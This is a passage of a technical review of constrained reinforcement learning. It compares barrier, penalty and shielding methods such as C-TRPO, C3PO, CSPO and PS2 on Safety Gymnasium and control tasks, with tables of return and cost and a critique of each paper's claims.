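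An error in the measured slack also does less harm in C-TRPO than in IPO, where it changes the weight of cost against reward. In C-TRPO, it changes the shape and length of a step that is still chosen to raise reward. Underestimating the slack makes the policy approach the limit more slowly, whereas overestimating it can let the policy exceed the limit.

### Following the central path without a schedule

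C-TRPO's path is closely related to the barrier methods it is meant to replace. In the one-parameter example, with the log barrier, no D_KL and infinitely small steps, C-TRPO's slack falls from 1 to 1/(1 + t) after time t. An ordinary barrier problem with a fixed weight of 1/t maximises θ − (1/t)·D_B, where D_B is the barrier divergence from the starting policy, and its optimum has the same slack. At t = 19, for example, both slacks are 0.05. C-TRPO's path is therefore a central path, because it passes through the optimum for every barrier weight. It continues towards the limit, whereas a method with a fixed barrier weight stops at one of these optima.

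Milosevic and colleagues prove that this continuous version never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. If several safe policies tie for best, it converges to the one closest to the starting policy, which meets only as many constraints with equality as optimality requires. The proof assumes exact gradients, a finite CMDP, a safe starting policy and a policy class that can represent every policy.

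When the algorithm takes finite steps, the true cost of the new policy is at most its predicted cost plus an error term. This term is smaller than CPO's because the barrier takes up part of the permitted distance, but it can still be as large as √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 14ε, which is usually too large to guarantee that the policy stays within the cost limit.

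Removing the shift also removes the safety margin. As the slack shrinks below the sampling error of the cost, up to half of the batches show a violation, and C-TRPO then switches to recovery. During recovery it only reduces cost, until the measured cost reaches a threshold below the limit. The experiments set this threshold at 80 per cent of the limit, so with a limit of 25, the cost has to fall to 20 before C-TRPO optimises reward again. Without the gap between threshold and limit, a policy that started outside the limit could get stuck at it. But the gap also restores a margin after each measured violation, so the average policy late in training may still be some way inside the limit.

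### C-TRPO against CPO and eight other algorithms

Milosevic and colleagues trained C-TRPO and nine baselines on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, with 10 million steps and five seeds per task. Four tasks reward a robot for the distance it travels and penalise high speed, and the other four involve navigation. They set β to 1 throughout. They recorded return, final cost and cost regret, which is the sum of the amounts by which the cost exceeded the limit during training. The limit appears to have been 25, the value in the C3PO paper, which repeats most of the baseline figures. The table gives return, with final cost in brackets.

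| Task | C-TRPO | CPO | Cost regret, C-TRPO | Cost regret, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,099 (18.8) | 3,107 (25.1) | 244 | 1,324 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,834 (20.0) | 2,824 (23.1) | 105 | 1,142 |
| Humanoid | 5,513 (12.2) | 5,570 (16.2) | 186 | 117 |
| Hopper | 1,669 (20.4) | 1,696 (25.7) | 1,056 | 3,568 |
| RacecarCircle | 30.3 (21.7) | 29.8 (23.1) | 1,466 | 2,247 |
| PointGoal | 20.9 (29.6) | 20.4 (28.2) | 2,460 | 2,532 |
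| PointPush | 0.9 (27.1) | 0.7 (28.9) | 2,626 | 2,701 |
| CarButton | 1.0 (36.8) | 1.1 (33.5) | 6,300 | 6,067 |

On Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, C-TRPO reduced cost regret by 70 to 91 per cent with almost no loss of reward, so its unused budget on these tasks is not evidence of conservatism. On the last three tasks, the two algorithms performed about equally, and both ended above the limit. The paper's overall average places C-TRPO among the algorithms that are probably safe, even though it exceeded the limit on those three tasks. The Lagrangian version of TRPO ended within the limit on Ant, at a cost of 20.8, but had eleven times C-TRPO's cost regret.

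An ablation added the recovery gap to CPO and removed it from C-TRPO. The gap made both algorithms safer and slightly reduced C-TRPO's return. C-TRPO without the gap still had lower cost regret than CPO with it, so the barrier divergence itself contributes to safety. On Ant, return stayed about the same for β up to 1 and fell at higher values. Milosevic and colleagues attribute part of that fall to the estimate of D_B being noisier than that of D_KL. Cost regret rose as they added more noise to the predicted costs, and return dropped slightly at a noise level of 0.5.

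### Does a fixed barrier's bias explain low reward?

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that a fixed barrier biases the solution and can therefore reduce reward. They cite Müller and Cayci (2024), *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, for the bias and their own C-TRPO paper for the lower reward.

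Müller and Cayci don't study cost limits at all. They consider an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent maximises R(π) − τ·D(π, π₀), where D is a KL-type distance from a reference policy π₀ and τ is the strength of the regularisation. Let π* be the best policy for R and π_τ the best for the regularised objective. Since π_τ is at least as good as π* on the regularised objective, and D is never negative,

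R(π_τ) ≥ R(π_τ) − τ·D(π_τ, π₀) ≥ R(π*) − τ·D(π*, π₀).

The regularisation therefore lowers the return by at most τ·D(π*, π₀). The same proof works for other regularisers, but it gives no useful bound for a log barrier if the best policy lies on the constraint boundary, because the barrier is infinite there.

Müller and Cayci's main result is that the loss from KL regularisation is much smaller. Up to a polynomial factor, it shrinks like e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ is a positive number that depends on the problem. With Δ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the exponential is about 0.00005. In the one-parameter example, the loss from a log barrier with a weight of 0.1 is 0.1. The paper supports the general point that a regulariser can change the best policy, but not that the change is large. Its proof that the regularised optima lie on a gradient path of the original reward is more relevant, because C-TRPO uses the same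 kind of central-path property.

The C-TRPO experiments are weak evidence that the bias lowers reward. IPO, the baseline with a fixed log barrier, had much lower returns than C-TRPO on two navigation tasks, with 1.5 against 30.3 on RacecarCircle and 6.6 against 20.9 on PointGoal. But IPO's costs on these tasks were 24.6 and 25.6 against a limit of 25, whereas an inward shift would have left them clearly below the limit. On RacecarCircle, PPO without a constraint had a return of only 40.8 at a cost of 200, so a slack of 0.4 can't explain IPO's loss of almost 29. IPO more likely suffered from poor tuning or settled in a poor local optimum. On Humanoid, IPO's return of 5,887 was higher than C-TRPO's.

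### C3PO, line by line

C-TRPO inherits the slow update of TRPO and needs a separate rule for unsafe policies. C3PO replaces the barrier divergence with a linear penalty in PPO's loss. Its inputs are a starting policy, value functions for reward and cost, the cost limit, a penalty weight κ for each round and a rate w between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
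2. Estimate the reward and cost advantages, and the slack s.
3. Minimise PPO's loss plus κ·max(0, x − min(s, w·s)), where x is the rise in cost that the cost advantages predict.
4. Fit the value functions to the new data.

C3PO computes x with PPO's clip but keeps the larger of the clipped and unclipped cost terms, so clipping never lowers a policy's estimated cost.

When the slack s is positive, min(s, w·s) equals w·s. Milosevic and colleagues set w to 0.05, so an update can raise the cost by up to 0.5 without a penalty at a slack of 10, and by up to 0.05 at a slack of 1. If the policy exceeds the limit by 3, both s and the minimum are −3, and an update avoids the penalty only by lowering the predicted cost by 3, as in P3O. With w = 1, C3PO is identical to P3O at any slack.

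C3PO keeps the cost increase x from each update below 0.05·s, where s is the remaining slack, so the slack takes at least about 14 updates to halve. A control barrier function applies the same rule to the state of a robot. C3PO's limit is similar to lowering the barrier weight by 5 per cent at a time, and for updates that raise the cost, it is equivalent to keeping the log barrier's D_B below 0.0013. C3PO therefore approximates the pace of a central path, but it does not reproduce C-TRPO's trade-off between directions, because it limits D_KL separately. The C3PO paper does not measure how close its policies come to the central path.

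The weight κ determines how strictly the policy keeps to this pace. The C3PO paper proves that each update has the same solutions as its constrained version if κ is large enough and the problem is concave. κ has to exceed the multiplier for the current update, which may be higher than the multiplier at the final optimum. If the first units of cost bring the most reward, for example, κ has to be largest early in training. The paper mentions a linear schedule for κ but lists only κ = 30 in its settings, without a start or end value. It also doesn't compare the schedule with a constant κ, so the schedule's effect is unknown.

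C3PO's optimum is not shifted if x is exact, but noise in x can shift it, as it does in P3O. If κ is 30 times the correct multiplier, the policy stops where w·s is about 1.8 standard errors of x. With w = 0.05, the slack at that point is 37 standard errors, so a standard error of 0.1 stops the policy at a slack of 3.7. P3O would stop at 0.18 because it compares the estimate with the whole slack, although errors in the measured slack affect P3O more. Approaching the limit slowly therefore requires accurate estimates of small changes in cost.

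### Reaching the limit too early

Milosevic and colleagues also argue that a policy that reaches the limit early may get stuck in a poor local optimum. This can happen with a neural network, because the limit is a curved surface in parameter space and the safe region may be non-convex. It is not a risk in a finite CMDP whose policy class can represent every policy.

A simplified example shows how a dent can trap a policy. Suppose the reward is y + 0.2x, and a policy is safe if y ≤ 1, except between x = 1 and x = 2, where the limit is y ≤ 0.7. A policy that reaches y = 1 while x is still below 1 will meet the edge of the dent. To get past, it would first have to lower its reward by 0.3, which a method that follows the local gradient won't do. A policy at y = 0.5 can keep increasing x, pass under the dent and raise y later. At x = 5 and y = 1 its reward is 2, compared with 1.2 for the policy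 stuck at x = 1.

This argument supports moderate caution early in training, but not a permanent margin. A method that temporarily crosses the limit could also get past the same dent, and caution would not help if the dent reached all the way down.

The evidence for the argument is mixed. Milosevic and colleagues show learning curves in which C3PO stays within the cost limit from early on and ends with more reward than Lagrangian methods, but they describe one set of these examples as hand-picked in a caption. The full results use the same eight tasks, five seeds, 10 million steps and cost limit of 25. The table again gives return, with cost in brackets.

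| Task | C3PO | C-TRPO | P3O | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 (15.0) | 3,019 (13.2) | 3,122 (21.2) | 3,210 (28.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 (13.3) | 2,841 (12.1) | 3,020 (27.0) | 3,033 (23.2) |
| Humanoid | 5,389 (1.2) | 5,746 (12.2) | 5,492 (4.2) | 5,814 (12.7) |
| Hopper | 1,674 (9.9) | 1,621 (17.7) | 1,633 (14.6) | 240 (38.8) |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 (5.0) | 29.5 (20.2) | 0.9 (13.1) | 30.9 (31.7) |
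| PointGoal | 23.8 (37.9) | 19.3 (23.3) | 5.7 (17.1) | 9.4 (22.5) |
| PointPush | 4.5 (20.2) | 1.0 (25.3) | 0.7 (14.1) | 0.6 (18.2) |
| CarButton | 2.3 (53.4) | 1.1 (34.0) | 0.2 (40.9) | 0.3 (39.2) |

P3O is C3PO with w = 1, so comparing the two comes closest to testing the effect of approaching the limit slowly. On RacecarCircle, P3O ended with almost no reward and about half of its budget unused, while C3PO had a return of 25.9. This is consistent with early contact with the limit trapping the policy. But CPO, which reacts only when an update would reach the limit, had a return of 29.8 there, so early contact does not always trap a policy. P3O also had higher returns than C3PO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. Running C3PO with w = 1 and the same κ would have given a cleaner comparison.

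Among the methods that stayed within the cost limit, C3PO had the highest return on Hopper and PointPush. But on PointGoal and CarButton its cost was 52 and 114 per cent above the limit, which contradicts the paper's claim of reliable feasibility. On RacecarCircle it used only a fifth of its cost budget and its return was 12 per cent lower than C-TRPO's, which looks like conservatism. Noise in the predicted cost may be the reason. On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO had a slightly lower cost than C3PO and a 16 per cent higher return, so unused budget does not explain C3PO's low return there.

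Neither C-TRPO nor C3PO requires choosing a fixed barrier weight, but both have other settings to choose. C-TRPO needs values for β, δ and the recovery level, and with s·log s the right β depends on the scale of the costs. C3PO needs values for w and κ, and the results suggest that no single pair suits every task. A larger κ might lower the cost on PointGoal and CarButton, but on RacecarCircle it would probably leave even more of the budget unused. A larger w would weaken the effect of noise and shorten the approach to the limit, but the algorithm would reach the limit earlier.

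## How barrier and penalty weights fare in comparative experiments of 2026

In most of the experiments above, researchers tested their own barrier method. *CSPO* instead compares a Lagrangian method with eleven baselines, including IPO. Its researchers had no reason to favor the barrier, but they also had little reason to tune it well.

### IPO as a baseline for CSPO

Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) adds a quadratic penalty, which acts only beyond the limit, to a learned multiplier λ. If x is the predicted excess cost, the effective multiplier is

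λ + α·max(0, x)/‖∇C‖²,

where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The second term appears as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, while λ takes many batches to grow. To first order, the shortest way back to the limit is a move of length x/‖∇C‖, and a gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone covers a fraction α of it. The penalty's curvature along the cost gradient is therefore about α, however steeply the cost changes with the parameters. Once λ is correct, the policy can settle at the limit itself, where the penalty is zero.

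The pseudocode computes ‖∇C‖ without the factor of 1/(1 − γ) that the loss contains. At γ = 0.99, this would make the correction 10,000 times as strong as intended, unless CSPO's clipping of the scaling prevents it.

The comparison covers nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, 10 million steps and five seeds. Five tasks reward movement under a speed limit, and four involve navigation. The table gives return, with cost in brackets. Both are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the results. EPO, in the last column, uses an adaptive penalty that is zero when cost is within the limit.

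| Task | CSPO | IPO | PPO-Lagrangian | C-TRPO | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,124 (26.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,043 (18.0) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,270 (30.4) | 6,415 (25.5) | 5,451 (15.9) | 5,746 (13.1) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,826 (23.8) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,749 (15.3) | 2,102 (10.9) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 186 (27.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,597 (23.2) | 1,340 (12.1) |
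| Swimmer | 91.4 (4.8) | 45.3 (25.6) | 64.3 (30.5) | 68.2 (16.5) | 41.9 (19.2) |
| CarButton | 0.70 (23.4) | 1.13 (34.7) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.14 (24.2) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.4 (27.1) | 27.7 (26.8) | 23.1 (28.3) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| PointButton | 10.2 (24.4) | 7.9 (28.6) | 9.1 (24.1) | 6.5 (28.9) | 6.4 (24.3) |
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 23.4 (27.5) | 21.8 (22.0) | 19.3 (24.8) | 20.2 (24.6) |

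IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, whereas a heavy barrier would keep the cost below it. On Hopper, IPO had almost no return at a cost of 27.1, while CPO had a return of 1,639 at a cost of 28.1, so something other than caution evidently made IPO's training fail there.

It is hard to say what went wrong, because the settings list only a "penalty factor" of 10 for IPO, without defining it. If the factor is the barrier weight η, the barrier is fairly heavy, with an effective multiplier of 1 at a slack of 10. If it is t, then η is 0.1 and the multiplier reaches 1 only at a slack of 0.1. The error in the measured cost is probably much larger than 0.1, because each batch holds 20,000 steps, or about 20 episodes. The factor could also be the cap on the multiplier in the OmniSafe library, which the researchers used for the baselines, and in that case the barrier weight is unknown.

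IPO's barrier factor η was the same on all nine tasks rather than tuned for each, whereas CSPO used α = 0.85 for the speed-limit tasks and 0.3 for navigation. η is in units of reward, and returns range from about 1 on CarButton to over 6,000 on Humanoid. Unless the code normalises the advantages, a single η therefore makes the barrier very steep on Humanoid and very heavy on CarButton.

IPO's results seem to depend heavily on implementation and tuning. On PointGoal, its return is 23.4 at a cost of 27.5 here, but it was 6.6 at a cost of 25.6 in the C-TRPO experiments of Milosevic and colleagues, which also used five seeds and 10 million steps. C-TRPO's return on that task hardly differs between the two papers.

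The CSPO researchers also measured how long violations last. On PointGoal, the average cost took 3.1 epochs (rounds of data collection) to return below the limit with CSPO and 7.1 with PPO-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, it took 8.2 and 26.3 epochs. Recovery time is more informative about oscillation than final cost, but the full results compare CSPO with only five other methods, which do not include IPO.

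APPO, an augmented Lagrangian method, recovered in 3.2 epochs on HalfCheetah, faster than CSPO. The CSPO researchers argue that CSPO's higher returns compared with APPO isolate the benefit of scaling by the cost gradient. But APPO's penalty also starts before the limit, 5 units of cost early with its penalty factor of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1. Running CSPO without the scaling would be a cleaner test.

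### A quadratic penalty without a multiplier

CSPO needs its learned multiplier because a quadratic penalty alone always leaves some violation if the constraint matters. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, accept a small violation in exchange for a simpler algorithm. Their agent has no task reward. It tries to visit all combinations of states and actions as evenly as possible, which means maximising the entropy F of its visit frequencies, while it respects a limit on cost or stays close to an expert's behaviour. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method maximises

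F(θ) − β·max(0, x)²,

where x is the excess over the limit and β is the penalty weight.

The method constructs pseudo-rewards because entropy is not a sum of rewards. It estimates the visit frequencies from each batch and differentiates the entropy with respect to them. Each combination then gets a pseudo-reward of −log(frequency) − 1, which is 3.6 for a combination with 1 per cent of the visits and −0.3 for one with half of them. The method constructs pseudo-rewards for the constraint in the same way, and an ordinary policy gradient uses both.

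With the quadratic penalty, the optimum in the one-parameter example is θ = 1 + 1/(2β), where the curvature is 2β. With β = 10, θ settles 0.05 beyond the limit, and the step size must stay below 0.1. Halving the violation requires doubling β, which halves the largest stable step size. A log barrier with η = 0.05 also needs a step size below 0.1, but θ settles 0.05 short of the limit.

When the correct multiplier λ doubles, the violation under the quadratic penalty, λ/(2β), also doubles and the curvature stays at 2β, whereas under the log barrier the slack halves and the curvature quadruples. An error of σ in the measured cost changes the quadratic penalty's multiplier by at most 2βσ, wherever the policy is. A large β still amplifies noise, but this bound doesn't depend on the slack, while the log barrier's errors grow without limit as the slack approaches zero.

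Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best permitted entropy and exceeds the limit by at most ε, both in expectation. The earlier policy-gradient method they cite guarantees this only for averages over training, where a policy below the limit can offset one above it. They express costs as discounted averages per step, so at γ = 0.99 an excess of 0.01 corresponds to 1 unit of total discounted cost.

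Wolf and colleagues' proof requires only that some policy satisfies the constraint, even with no slack. A log barrier could not start in a problem where no policy has slack. They report that their method was robust to the choice of β and to gradient noise on a grid world, and that late in training it also satisfied the constraints on two continuous control tasks that the theory does not cover.

### A light and a heavy penalty on a vehicle and a quadrotor

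Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, tested a heavy weight more directly by training soft actor-critic with a low and a high penalty for violations. These penalties are zero inside the limit and do not diverge, so the results concern heavy weights in general rather than the logarithmic barrier.

In both tasks, the path the agent has to follow leaves the safe region. In the first, a simulated vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre while following a sine wave that swings 2.5 metres to each side. In the second, a quadrotor must stay below 3 metres while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres. Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and tested every policy on 1,000 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes without a violation and the interquartile mean of the tracking error.

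| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Control barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| PS2, analytic backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

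On the vehicle task, the high penalty eliminated violations but doubled the sideways error to 1.11 metres. Some error is unavoidable because the wave goes beyond the 1.8-metre limit. A vehicle that followed the wave perfectly up to the limit and stayed there until the wave came back would have an error of about 0.35 metres. A vehicle that tracked perfectly but went no further than about 0.8 metres from the centre, a metre short of the limit, would have an error of 1.11 metres. Imprecise steering may explain part of the measured error.

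A heavy penalty can improve safety with little loss of performance. On the quadrotor task, the high penalty made nearly all episodes safe and raised the position error by only 14 per cent, with overlapping confidence intervals.

One reason may be that the margin grows slowly with the weight of such a penalty. Suppose each metre closer to the limit earns 1 unit of reward, the vehicle's position varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and each violation incurs a fixed penalty. The best average position just inside the limit is then 0.27 metres from it with a penalty of 10, and 0.41 metres with a penalty of 1,000. Raising a log barrier's weight a hundredfold would make the slack about a hundred times as large, as long as λ stays the same. This model does not explain a margin of a metre on the vehicle task, so the heavy penalty may also have discouraged the agent from exploring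 near the limit.

The vehicle's sideways error varied less across seeds with the high penalty (0.99 to 1.25 metres) than with the low one (0.34 to 0.96 metres). This gives no sign that the high penalty made the outcome less repeatable, but final policies can't show whether it slowed training or made the gradients noisier.

The results of PS2, the method of Yun and colleagues, show that the vehicle could have tracked the path much better without leaving the safe region. PS2 permits an action only if a backup policy could still bring the system safely to a small region where a simple controller is known to keep it safe. On the vehicle task, replacing an analytic backup policy with a learned one raised the share of states from which this is possible from 0.23 to 0.33 and cut the tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. The conservatism here came from the limited size of this set of states, and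 no penalty weight was involved. Because PS2 also had a model of the dynamics, its lead over the high-penalty agent does not measure the effect of the penalty alone.

The control barrier function did worst of the safe methods. Its error was 1.75 metres, about the same as the 1.77 metres a vehicle would have if it ignored the wave and drove straight down the middle.

### A barrier that is really a hinge

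A penalty can also act after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study agents whose networks stay fixed after training and which adapt to a new task only through the record of earlier episodes in their input. A shield multiplies the probability of each action by

exp(−β·max(0, Q − T)),

where Q is the predicted future cost and T is a threshold based on the remaining cost budget. In the grid world used for the ablation, T is 1.25 times the remaining budget, so the shield tolerates a small predicted overspend.

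The penalty that Kwon and colleagues call a barrier is a hinge function, which is zero up to the threshold and linear beyond it. At β = 1, an action whose predicted cost is 1 unit above the threshold keeps 37 per cent of its weight, and one 3 units above keeps 5 per cent. A log barrier would instead multiply the action's probability by s^η, where s is the predicted slack, so the probability would fall to zero at the threshold.

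One experiment compared the hinge with the rule exp(−β·Q), which penalises all predicted cost however much budget is left. One model was trained with each rule at β = 1, and β was then varied at test time without retraining.

| β | Hinge: return | Hinge: cost | All predicted cost: return | All predicted cost: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.780 | 1.816 | 0.647 | 2.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.765 | 1.800 | 0.644 | 1.972 |
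| 1 | 0.769 | 1.750 | 0.633 | 1.833 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 1.489 | 0.590 | 1.633 |
| 5 | 0.382 | 1.057 | 0.434 | 1.379 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.948 | 0.128 | 0.859 |

At β = 1 the hinge gave more return at slightly lower cost, but neither rule is better at every β. The same β does not make the two rules equally strict, so comparing them at equal cost is fairer. Interpolating between the rows gives the hinge a higher return wherever the costs overlap. At a cost of 1.38, for example, its return is about 0.54, against 0.43 for the other rule.

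Most of the gap in returns at β = 1 probably comes from training. Both rules leave the policy unchanged as β approaches zero, yet the returns already differ by 0.133 at β = 0.1, almost as much as the 0.136 at β = 1. The two models had evidently learned different policies. Testing both rules on the same trained model would show how much the shape of the penalty matters at test time.

Raising β from 1 to 10 cut the return under the hinge penalty by 72 per cent. This is surprising because the hinge doesn't penalise actions that stay within budget. In the main experiments on this grid world, budgets ranged from 1 to 15, far above the average cost in most episodes. If the ablation used the same budgets, the cost predictions must often have been too high. The shield uses the highest prediction of several critics, which makes such errors more likely, and a large β increases the resulting penalties.

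The same problem is clearer in SafetyHalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The shield lowered the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35, with budgets of up to 5, but it also lowered the return from 253 to 154. In about a fifth of the decisions made with budget left, none of the sampled actions passed the shield's test, and sampling 16 actions instead of 4 did not help. Kwon and colleagues attribute this conservatism to prediction errors, which were largest on this task.

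### Reading a table of returns and costs

A cost below the limit is evidence of conservatism only if another policy within the limit had a higher return. On Hopper, CSPO left 72 per cent of its budget unused but still had the highest return in the table, so the unused budget doesn't indicate lost reward. On Ant, EPO had a return of 2,755 at a cost of 13.9, while CSPO had a return of 3,232 at a cost of 24.5. EPO's policy may therefore be conservative, even though its penalty is zero inside the limit.

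On HalfCheetah, C-TRPO's return was 37 per cent higher than CSPO's at almost the same cost. CSPO's policy could have improved without moving closer to the cost limit, so its distance from the limit does not explain its lower return.

An average can also hide an unsafe run. If five runs have costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 60, their mean is 29.2 but their interquartile mean is 22, which looks safe under a limit of 25. Discarding extreme runs makes sense for comparing algorithms, but anyone deploying one of the policies needs to know about the run with a cost of 60.

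The spread of returns across seeds does not measure gradient variance. On Hopper, the confidence interval for IPO's return was only ±9, compared with ±70 for CSPO and ±475 for PPO-Lagrangian, because IPO's runs all failed in much the same way. The interval can also be wide when gradients are accurate, if some runs settle in a poor local optimum and others find a good one.
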